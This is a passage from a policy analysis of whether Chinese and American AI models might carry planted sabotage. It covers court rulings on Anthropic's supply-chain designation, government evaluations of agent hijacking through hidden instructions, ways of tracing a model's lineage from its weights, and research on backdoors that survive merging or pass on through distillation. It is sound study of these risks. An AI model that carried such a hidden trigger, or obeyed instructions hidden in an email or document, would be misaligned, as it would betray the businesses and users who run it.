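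Anthropic's answer addresses remote control well but planted behavior less well. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines can also say that its copy is fixed, the developer has no access to it, and its own engineers tested it before use. If those facts don't rule out a hidden trigger in Qwen, they don't rule one out in Claude either.

The district court set the designation aside on August 27. It held that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for the company's public criticism, and that Anthropic did not fit the statute, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a military system. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court said that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, but it found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would.

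The judge accepted premises close to the symmetry argument's but still asked for evidence about the particular supplier. She also doubted that the government believed its own accusation. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to provide its services. On March 4, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael wrote to the company that the two sides were "very close."

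Her reasoning does not apply as easily to Alibaba or Zhipu. The Pentagon's original instructions for applying the law described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence, terrorists or other hostile elements. A judge might more readily accept that a company controlled by a rival government fits that description.

Anthropic lost a parallel case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. That law covers manipulation by "any person," and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court also relied on Anthropic's ability, in theory, to send updates.

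Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The second designation remains in force.

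Neither court found that Anthropic had planted anything in Claude. If the appeals court's reading stands, ordinary safety training by almost any developer could count as a supply-chain risk, so the label is poor evidence of sabotage.

The dispute also bears on how freely American developers can refuse their government. Anthropic refused in public and took the government to court, but it lost its Pentagon business. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic is right, another developer might agree more readily to the next request, including a secret one.

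### China's restrictions on American technology

Chinese officials judge technology by its origin too. In 2014 the central government barred Microsoft's Windows 8 from its new computers. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. The regulator didn't publish technical findings. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that new purchasing guidelines would phase out American processors from Intel and AMD in government computers.

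In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator did not publicly identify one.

These decisions share some weaknesses with American bans on Chinese models. The Micron ruling came seven months after Washington imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, so retaliation is a plausible motive. But China had a better-documented reason to worry about American equipment than Americans have to worry about Chinese models, because the NSA had tampered with exported routers.

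Chinese developers have been less wary of American weights. DeepSeek built some of its smaller R1 models on Meta's Llama, even though a hidden behavior in Llama could have carried over to them.

### A buyer in India, Brazil or the European Union

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) divides the world into "producer states," in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states," which are all the others, to varying degrees. A buyer in a dependent state has to consider two foreign governments, and the symmetry argument is stronger for that buyer because the two governments' motives differ less.

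A Brazilian oil company might start with the same 2 in 10,000 chance from leaders, employees and outsiders as in the earlier example, then add 6 in 10,000 for the Chinese government or 3 in 10,000 for the American government. The totals are 8 and 5 in 10,000, so the Chinese model is 1.6 times as risky as the American one, compared with four times for the electricity company in Ohio. The Brazilian company might also swap the two government figures, since documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2013 that the NSA had spied on Petrobras, Brazil's state-controlled oil company.

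India has more reason to fear China. Indian and Chinese soldiers fought a deadly battle on their disputed border in 2020, and India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps soon afterwards. But in early 2025, its finance ministry told staff to avoid ChatGPT, an American service, as well as DeepSeek on office devices, to protect confidential documents. The rule addressed where the data would go, regardless of the company's country.

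The United States is an ally of European Union countries but has also spied on European leaders. EU countries can choose Mistral, whose models come under French law, though users of its open weights usually can't inspect the training data either. Mistral also works with the French armed forces, so an Indian ministry that counted military customers against Zhipu would have to count them against Mistral too.

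American accountability also protects foreign buyers less than it protects Americans. Section 702 surveillance targets foreigners abroad, and Anthropic's disputed restriction protected Americans from mass surveillance. The company's terms for the Pentagon already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. None of this involves sabotaging a model, but a Brazilian ministry cannot assume that a developer willing to defy Washington over Americans' privacy would do the same for Brazilians.

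Such buyers may worry about losing access as much as about sabotage. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost Anthropic's most advanced models in June 2026. Few governments can avoid this risk by training their own leading models, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for such work. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend partial protections, including negotiated guarantees of access, running models on domestic machines, regional cooperation and keeping open-weight models in reserve. None of these would remove a behavior already in a model's weights.

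A buyer with no strong loyalty to the United States or China can use one country's model to check the other's. A bank in São Paulo, for example, could have an American model write code and a Chinese model review it. The two governments are unlikely to cooperate on a backdoor, so neither would have a reason to make its country's model overlook a flaw planted by the other. The second model might still miss the flaw, especially if it looked like an ordinary mistake. The check would also be weaker if one developer had trained its model on the other's outputs, or if an outsider had poisoned public data that both had used.

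## Who benefits from judging Chinese models dangerous or safe?

Few buyers can search a model for hidden behavior themselves, so they depend on what companies, officials and researchers tell them. Most of these sources would benefit from being believed. Some of the largest American companies make money when Chinese models stay available, so a source's country doesn't reliably show where its interests lie.

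### The July 2026 dispute

On July 16, 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of several public rankings at a far lower price than comparable American models. A week later Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of copying American models. According to Uren, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table." Moonshot denied the accusation.

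According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), officials also floated declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, and having intelligence agencies and financial regulators issue warning letters. The officials publicly complained about stolen technology rather than sabotage.

American companies took opposing sides on open-weight models within days, and OpenAI seemed to take both. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and dozens of other companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on such models. OpenAI and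 Google signed that weekend, although both offer mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

### What closed-model developers would gain

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to models whose weights they don't release. A company can download Kimi K3 without paying either of them, so both could gain customers if the US government restricted Chinese open-weight models.

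In a March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled," compared it to Huawei, and warned that Beijing could compel the company to manipulate its models to cause harm (OpenAI, 2025). The public record supports the warning about compulsion better than the claim of state control, since a private hedge fund paid for DeepSeek's early research.

In *OpenAI #11*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's proposals anticompetitive and thought the company had failed to understand that DeepSeek publishes its weights. Publishing the weights is a good answer to fears of later tampering, but not to fears of harm that DeepSeek trained into the model beforehand.

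OpenAI's claim that users of this "freely available" model give up their privacy is weaker, because it is true only of people who use DeepSeek's hosted service.

OpenAI suggested that allied countries seeking the freest access to American AI chips might have to keep Chinese models that create security risks out of their data centers, but it did not ask for a general ban. It also cited Chinese competition when it asked for relief from state AI laws and permission to keep training on copyrighted material. It wanted the government to check foreign models for back doors, while American companies would work with government testers on a "purely voluntary and optional basis."

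Anthropic also raised concerns about DeepSeek's R1 that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*. In July 2026, however, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. It conceded that barring American businesses from using them "would protect US AI companies from competition." It argued that this would not address the real dangers, because an authoritarian government could seek military superiority with an unpublished model and criminals would ignore a rule written for legitimate businesses.

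Anthropic instead asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two measures would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its opposition to a ban doesn't show that it is indifferent to competition from them. Just Security calls the company's position an indirect way of eliminating its main open-source rivals. Even so, Anthropic did not mention planted behavior, the concern most likely to scare customers away from Kimi.

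The developers may say something different in private. Uren cites an unnamed source, described by Axios as close to the Trump administration, who said that leading AI developers or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. The quoted claim doesn't name the companies, and it conflicts with Anthropic's account only if Anthropic was one of them.

### Who gains if the models stay available

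Nvidia sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model. The State of AI points out that thousands of companies running their own models would buy considerably more chips than a few companies selling access to theirs. Cloud providers such as Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computers regardless of which country's model runs on them, and startups get a capable model without paying to train one. All of these groups signed the joint letter.

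Investors, including Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, also signed. Andreessen Horowitz had backed the maker of Cursor, which relies on a Moonshot model. Cursor's owner, SpaceX, signed too. A ban that forced such companies to replace their models would cost their owners money.

The letter is poor evidence of what OpenAI or Meta thinks about the safety of Qwen. Its signatories defended open-weight models without mentioning China, although Chinese developers dominate that category. They wrote about American leadership, so a company hoping to sell American open-weight models in place of Chinese ones could have signed without objection.

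The signatories' main safety argument was that many researchers can examine open weights and find flaws, as programmers do with open-source software. This comparison overstates how easily researchers can find flaws, since nobody can read weights like source code. Anthropic also disputed the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, and said that only tests before release could settle the question. The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and that altered versions are hard to trace.

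Some organizations that have published findings about Chinese models also signed. CrowdStrike had reported insecure code written by R1 eight months earlier, so that finding is hard to dismiss as the work of a company hostile to open weights. Interconnects, which had judged the Chinese models of 2025 very likely safe, also signed.

Security companies can profit whether Chinese models are judged dangerous or safe. Fear of a model helps them sell inspection and monitoring, and wide use of open-weight models gives them more systems to protect. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI developers have a similar motive, since announcing how dangerous their own models are may help them raise the enormous sums they need.

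### Legislators, Chinese developers and Beijing

Members of Congress could lose an election if they dismiss the danger of sabotage shortly before an attack, but warning of sabotage that never happens does them almost no political harm. Even sincere legislators will therefore tend to warn too often.

Chinese developers need foreigners to trust their models. Uren reports that Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models." Developers also choose which of their own test results to publish, and DeepSeek's choices made its V4 Pro look stronger than it did in CAISI's evaluation. The model matched American models about two months old by DeepSeek's figures, but CAISI found that it performed more like one eight months old.

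Beijing has promoted AI as a public good for all humankind, and it benefits when buyers see American warnings as protectionism. But it also wants to limit the damage powerful models could do, and has considered restricting their export. Chinese officials therefore have some reason to call a model dangerous, at least when justifying limits on its export.

### How much does an interest weaken a claim?

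A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check the claim, but doesn't show that it is false. Let *a* be the chance that the company would warn about a model if the danger were real, and *b* the chance that it would give the same warning if there were no danger. The warning should multiply a reader's odds that the model is dangerous by *a* / *b*.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is dangerous. If a competitor would warn 90 percent of the time when the model is dangerous and 60 percent of the time when it is harmless, its warning should raise the buyer's estimate to only about 7 percent. If a laboratory with nothing to gain would warn 90 percent of the time when the model is dangerous and 9 percent of the time when it is harmless, its warning should raise the estimate to about 34 percent. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, the competitor's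 warning should lower the estimate only if the competitor is more likely to warn about a harmless model than a dangerous one.

The same reasoning applies to claims that a model is safe. Nvidia would probably defend open weights whether or not a particular Chinese model was safe, so its defense should barely change a buyer's estimate of the risk. An admission against the speaker's own interest is stronger evidence. Uren reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, wrote that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, although that explanation would have made the American models look better.

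When someone publishes evidence that others can check, their motive hardly matters. If OpenAI released a prompt that made every downloaded copy of a DeepSeek model leave login checks out of the code it wrote, anyone could test the prompt, including people who disliked OpenAI.

### CAISI's evaluations as a test case

CAISI is part of NIST, which belongs to the Commerce Department, so its results could serve the administration's trade policy. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted."

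The table gives one unfavorable and one favorable result from each of five evaluations. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that a model working with it will follow them.

| Report | Chinese models | Unfavorable result | Favorable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as leading American models to obey hijackers | None among the main findings, apart from a rise in downloads |
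| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Trailed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 at complex software tasks | Beat gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, on seven of eight tests |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the best American models | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Refused none of 10 tasks that involved building attack software | No publicly available hijacking attack succeeded |
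| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Never took full control of a target in 41 tasks; the best models did so in 20 on average | Completed a simulated attack on a company network once in 10 attempts |

The choice of comparison models was a serious weakness of the first evaluation. CAISI reported that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every test. That is some evidence of which country leads, but a company that needs to run its own model can't download GPT-5. It could download gpt-oss, which DeepSeek V3.1 beat on six of eight tests in CAISI's later figures. That comparison is also imperfect, because gpt-oss is much smaller and cheaper to run.

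CAISI also reported in 2025 that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. In its V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI said it had excluded from the cost comparison American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the test. CAISI would probably not have published that V4 Pro was usually cheaper if it were determined to make DeepSeek look bad.

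The safeguard tests in the GLM-5.2 report mix the effect of country with the effect of openness. CAISI tested closed American models with their developers' external filters switched on, and open Chinese models with no added filters. This fairly reflects what users of each model would get, but a company deciding between American and Chinese open weights would need a test of both without filters.

Other critics objected to the government's wording. Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, accused NIST of turning open science into a security scare, and noted that its 2025 report contained no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. Hartford makes open models himself, so he has an interest too. He is right that being easy to hijack is a defect, not sabotage. But none of the report's main findings came from a search for secret triggers, so it doesn't rule out planted behavior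 in DeepSeek's models.

CAISI's measurements aren't open to the common complaint that warnings about Chinese AI blame the weights for risks that come from the developer's app. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the 2025 tests on local copies of DeepSeek's weights. For GLM-5.2, it again downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and warned that Z.ai's hosted service might give different results.

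### Which results can outsiders reproduce?

Anyone with enough computing power can repeat much of the capability testing. CAISI used several public tests, such as ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. It also described its settings and limits, and reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to rule out errors in its setup. Repeated tests are still unlikely to give exactly the same scores. GLM-5.2 scored about 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's report and 24 percent in the joint assessment with the UK later that month, so a difference of a few points between two models may mean little.

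Outsiders can't repeat the hijacking and safeguard tests because CAISI keeps the questions private. The malicious hacking test has only 30 requests. With one answer to each, a rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Keeping test questions secret does have a purpose, since a developer may train a model on public ones, deliberately or by accident, and so inflate its score. Z.ai said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a public coding test, against 87 for Opus 4.8, and 42 percent on CAISI's private test of translating programs between languages, against 61. The wider gap on the private test may mean that public scores overstate GLM-5.2's ability, or just that it is worse at translating programs.

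CAISI committed in advance to its overall set of tests for V4 Pro, so it couldn't pick only those that DeepSeek failed. It may have less control over which evaluations are published. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing some assessments, and that CAISI had stopped publishing results on political slant. Khanna has a partisan interest in embarrassing the administration, and he was asking the Commerce Secretary to explain the press reports, not confirming them. If they are correct, some evaluations are missing from the public record, and outsiders can't tell whether those would have made Chinese models look better or worse.

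### Does a country label change the verdict?

An evaluator who expects Chinese models to be worse might grade them more harshly without meaning to. In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale tested AI graders for a related bias. They had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral write 4,800 statements on 24 contested subjects. The same four models then rated how much they agreed with each statement, either with no author named or with one of various authors named, for 192,000 ratings in all. The models' ratings were largely similar when no author was named. When the researchers attributed the same statements to a person from China, all four models gave lower agreement ratings, with the largest drop in DeepSeek's.

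This is only indirect evidence about evaluations of Chinese AI, because the label described a person rather than a model, and agreeing with an opinion is different from judging whether code is secure.

Research on how country labels affect people is much older and mostly concerns ordinary goods. In 1965 Robert Schooler gave Guatemalan students identical juice and cloth labeled as coming from different countries, and the labels changed their ratings. Later studies often found similar effects, though labels tend to affect opinions about quality more than intentions to buy. An engineer who can run a model may rely less on its label than a student judging cloth, but the label might matter more when the engineer is judging the risk of planted behavior, which is hard to observe.

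Country labels can affect only some kinds of tests. CAISI scored its program-translation test by checking whether the finished programs passed hidden cases, but it used AI graders to decide whether answers complied with malicious requests. An evaluator can guard against label bias by removing the model and developer names before grading, and can measure it by swapping the names on a sample of answers.

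### Checking an interested claim

A buyer can ask anyone who calls a model dangerous or safe to publish the prompts, settings and scores. If the prompts must stay private, the evaluator can publish a digital fingerprint of them before testing and release them after retiring the test. Outsiders could then confirm that nobody had changed the prompts to suit the result.

The evaluator should also give models from every country the same test, comparing open-weight models only with each other and using the same filters. Anthropic and Just Security both want the same safety testing for American and Chinese models, although they disagree about much else. The evaluator should judge the hosted service separately from the weights, because a finding about Z.ai's servers is irrelevant to a bank that runs GLM on its own computers.

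Independent replication is most convincing when it comes from someone who would have preferred a different result, but an evaluator with different interests is still useful. According to Uren, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months. The two bodies did not measure exactly the same thing, but both found a gap of less than a year, so that conclusion doesn't depend on trusting the Commerce Department.

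Replication is weaker evidence that a model contains no planted behavior, because American and Chinese laboratories could both search a sabotaged copy of Qwen and miss the trigger.

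## Can a model's country of origin be established?

A rule against Chinese models works only if buyers can tell which models are Chinese. They can when Alibaba publishes Qwen under its own name. But a company can download Qwen, train it further, rename it and sell access to the result. Its customers then have little besides the company's word as evidence of where the model came from.

### Cursor's Composer 2

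On March 19, 2026, Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model that it presented as its own. The announcement did not mention that the model was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a program that recorded it. One request contained a model name that included "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor had blocked such interception for its previous model and quickly did so again, so the discovery depended on an oversight.

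Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The Decoder credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery, while the House committees and VentureBeat credit an independent developer. Cursor kept its promise in May. *あなたが使うAIの「中身」、実は中国モデルかも 米企業のAPI利用で58％* (一色, 2026) reports that Composer 2.5 used the same base and that Cursor disclosed this at launch.

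In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said the company used Kimi through an authorized partnership with Fireworks AI, an American hosting company. Cursor's customers, however, did not know it was using Kimi. Moonshot's license requires the largest commercial products to display Kimi's name prominently, and VentureBeat suggested that Cursor may not have complied at first, although the partnership may have set different terms.

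Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes how Cursor trained it further, first on a large body of text that was mostly code, then by rewarding it for solving programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. A Cursor executive said that only about a quarter of the total computing went into the Kimi base. The Decoder reports this as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim. Both figures measure effort, which is a poor guide to what Composer 2 inherited. Planting a behavior takes very little computing, so the Kimi base could still be the source of a hidden trigger.

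### Airbnb and DoorDash

Airbnb runs customized versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash told the House committees that its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. The company estimated that it would need six months to replace one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

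Airbnb and DoorDash knew which models they were using, and the public found out partly because executives talked about it. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap," according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A DoorDash founder described on X how the company's code review system used Kimi K2.6. But a guest asking Airbnb for a refund has no practical way to identify the model that answers.

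Eastern Mirror reports that DoorDash's code review system sends harder tasks to an American model and simpler ones to Kimi, a Chinese model, so the system has no single country of origin. An accurate label would have to cover each model, and might change whenever DoorDash switched to a cheaper one.

The committees want an "AI bill of materials," which would list the models in a product, and a standard for identifying a model's origin. The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. Either measure would need to specify whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese.

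### South Korea's national models

South Korea's science ministry had to answer a similar question when it held a competition to develop a national AI model that would reduce dependence on foreign technology. In January 2026 it disqualified Naver Cloud, part of the country's largest internet company, for failing to meet the originality requirement, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

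Asia Business Daily reports that Naver had used encoder weights from Qwen unchanged. An encoder turns an input, such as an image, into numbers that the rest of the model can use. Naver said it had its own encoder and that its use of Qwen's was minimal, but the ministry did not consider this explanation because it arrived after the evaluation had begun.

The ministry let developers use open-source designs if they could show they had reset the weights and retrained them on their own data. Fine-tuning a foreign model did not count as developing a domestic one, according to Digital Today. The rule is clear and suits a government that wants domestic engineers to learn to build models. But it is a poor measure of danger, because one borrowed encoder can disqualify a model whose other parts are all Korean, while a model that Koreans trained from scratch on poisoned data would pass.

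### What developers declare

The simplest evidence of lineage is what a developer says about its own model. On Hugging Face, a developer can list the base model on the new model's page and state whether the new version is a fine-tune, a merge or a compressed copy. This information is self-reported, so it can be missing or wrong.

Licenses put some pressure on developers to disclose which model they built on. The MIT license requires anyone who redistributes the licensed material to keep its copyright notice, and Meta's Llama license requires developers who distribute a model built on Llama to start its name with "Llama". But many such obligations apply only when someone distributes the weights, so a company that sells access to a modified model on its own servers may not have to give its customers any notice.

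A model's files also contain clues to its origin. Two models with the same number of layers and the same list of tokens may be related, but developers often copy published designs without copying weights. South Korea's SK Telecom faced criticism because its model resembled one from DeepSeek. The company replied that the resemblance was in the code for running the model, which has no bearing on who trained the weights.

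### Comparing the weights

Investigators who have both models' weights can tell much more reliably whether the models are related. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which performs a small calculation and passes on the result. Swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the model's output, so their order is arbitrary and depends on the random numbers with which training began. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally keeps them in the same order. If the units in one model resemble those in the same positions in another, the models almost certainly share a starting point.

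*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a statistical test. The researchers score how closely the units in matching positions resemble each other. They then shuffle one model's units many times and calculate the score again for each shuffled copy. If *r* of *T* shuffled copies score at least as high as the original, the result is

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (1 + *T*).

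If the two models began from independent random numbers, the original order is statistically no different from the shuffles, and *p* will fall below 0.01 at most 1 percent of the time. This holds whatever text the developers used, so training on the same websites would not cause extra false alarms. Among 210 pairs of open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair, and they still worked after extensive fine-tuning.

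An investigator who compares an unidentified model with many candidates needs a much stricter threshold. With 2,000 unrelated candidates and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, about two would match by chance.

A developer could defeat this test by shuffling a model's units before release to hide its origin. Zhu and colleagues designed another test for that case. In many current models, each unit multiplies two intermediate values. The researchers pair the two models' units using one of these values, pair them again using the other, and check whether the pairings agree. They agree for related models even after shuffling. This test detected that Meta had made its small Llama 3.2 model by cutting down a larger Llama 3.1 model, and it worked even when someone had retrained individual layers from scratch. But it lacks the earlier test's mathematical guarantee about false alarms.

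*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two models' internal activations, the numbers a model produces while it processes text. The researchers give both models the same texts and record which texts each model represents as similar to one another. They score how well the two patterns agree, from 0 to 1, and treat a high score as evidence that one model comes from the other. They reported that the method still recognized a base model after fine-tuning on hundreds of billions of tokens, after merging, and after pruning, which removes parts of a model. The cutoff for a "high" score depends on how unrelated models usually score, so REEF's results are harder to turn into a probability of error.

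Neither method shows which of two related models came first, though release dates usually do. When they don't, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes another way to tell. The researchers found that some statistical properties of the weights, such as the number of extreme values, change steadily in one direction as training goes on. They combined these trends with the distances between models' weights to reconstruct family trees, including that of Meta's Llama 2.

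### A false alarm and a hidden model

A careless comparison of two models can lead to a false accusation. In early January 2026, the head of another Korean start-up claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model from the Korean company Upstage, was derived from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence included similar values in the two models' layer norms, small sets of weights that rescale the numbers passing between layers. Upstage held a public session and released training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to show that it had trained the model from random weights. Newsspace (2026) reports that the accuser apologized and accepted that similarity alone had not justified his conclusion.

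Similar layer norm weights are poor evidence that one model was copied from another, because developers usually start these weights at 1. Suppose the weights in two unrelated models still average 1 after training, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point in exactly the same direction, would be about 1 / (1 + 0.1²), or 0.99. That high score would come from the shared starting value, not from copying. A sound test has to compare the suspected pair's score with the scores of pairs known to be unrelated.

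Cursor hasn't published Composer 2's weights, so customers couldn't use any of these methods and would have to rely on the model's answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. It counts how often a suspect model and a possible base produce the same next token, and classes them as related if they agree significantly more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80 to 90 percent of those that existed. But the largest of these models had 4 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion. Cursor's extensive training would probably also make the resemblance fainter.

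Tracing a merged model to its base may not reveal all of its origins. The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models' weights, *w* = *λw*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*w*₂. This usually works only if both models are fine-tunes of the same base, because otherwise their units don't correspond. An investigator may therefore identify the base correctly but miss that one of the fine-tunes came from a developer in another country.

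Merging may also weaken behavior planted in one of the models. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that merging a backdoored model with others substantially reduced the backdoor's effect. But *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who expects a merge can design a backdoor to survive it, at least in image-recognition models.

### Why distillation is harder to trace

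Distillation trains one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher) without copying any weights. The student can have a different design and start from its own random weights, so a test that compares the two models' weights will correctly find them independent, even if much of the student's ability came from the teacher.

A student model's writing may offer some evidence of its teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that shared words and phrases were an unreliable guide to a student's teacher, but that students did pick up their teachers' patterns of sentence structure. A student may also call itself by its teacher's name, but this is weak evidence of deliberate distillation because the public internet contains many conversations copied from ChatGPT.

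A teacher's developer can prepare for this by watermarking its model's answers, which means slightly favoring certain words in a pattern that a computer can detect. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander and colleagues, 2024) found detectable traces in an open-weight student even when only 5 percent of its training text carried the watermark. The method can't trace answers that the developer released before it started watermarking.

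### The American distillation advisory

In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was likely aware of it. The companies allegedly got around regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations" and had teams of developers share premium subscriptions. According to the agencies, Moonshot used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and MiniMax tried to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product.

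Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. The original V3 and R1 were released before either model, in December 2024 and January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, but the stated period would still be wrong. These errors are a reason to be careful with the advisory's details about individual models, though they don't refute the general accusation.

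DeepSeek had already disputed part of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying V3 model contained many answers written by those models. Moonshot denied the White House's similar accusation in July 2026.

How much the Chinese models derive from American ones is also uncertain. Uren reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, thinks that people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change. Token counts can't settle this. Ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to train the original Kimi K2. But a small set of worked solutions, used late in training, can improve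 a model's reasoning far more than the same amount of ordinary web text.

The agencies also advised American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copying less useful. If the companies do this, some flaws in Chinese open-weight models could come from American developers. These flaws could affect American businesses that run the models, and a buyer who found one might well blame the Chinese developer.

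### What a model inherits

Perplexity's version of R1 shows that fine-tuning can remove a base model's behavior, so the chairmen of the two House committees overstate the case when they write that products built on a Chinese model each carry "the original model's training and behavior." But fine-tuning leaves in place any behavior that the new data doesn't train the model to change, so a backdoor can survive it.

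Distillation passes on the traits visible in the teacher model's answers. A student model trained on evasive answers about Taiwan will probably learn to evade, but a developer can prevent this by reading the answers and removing the evasive ones. However, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can also pick up traits that readers could not detect in the data.

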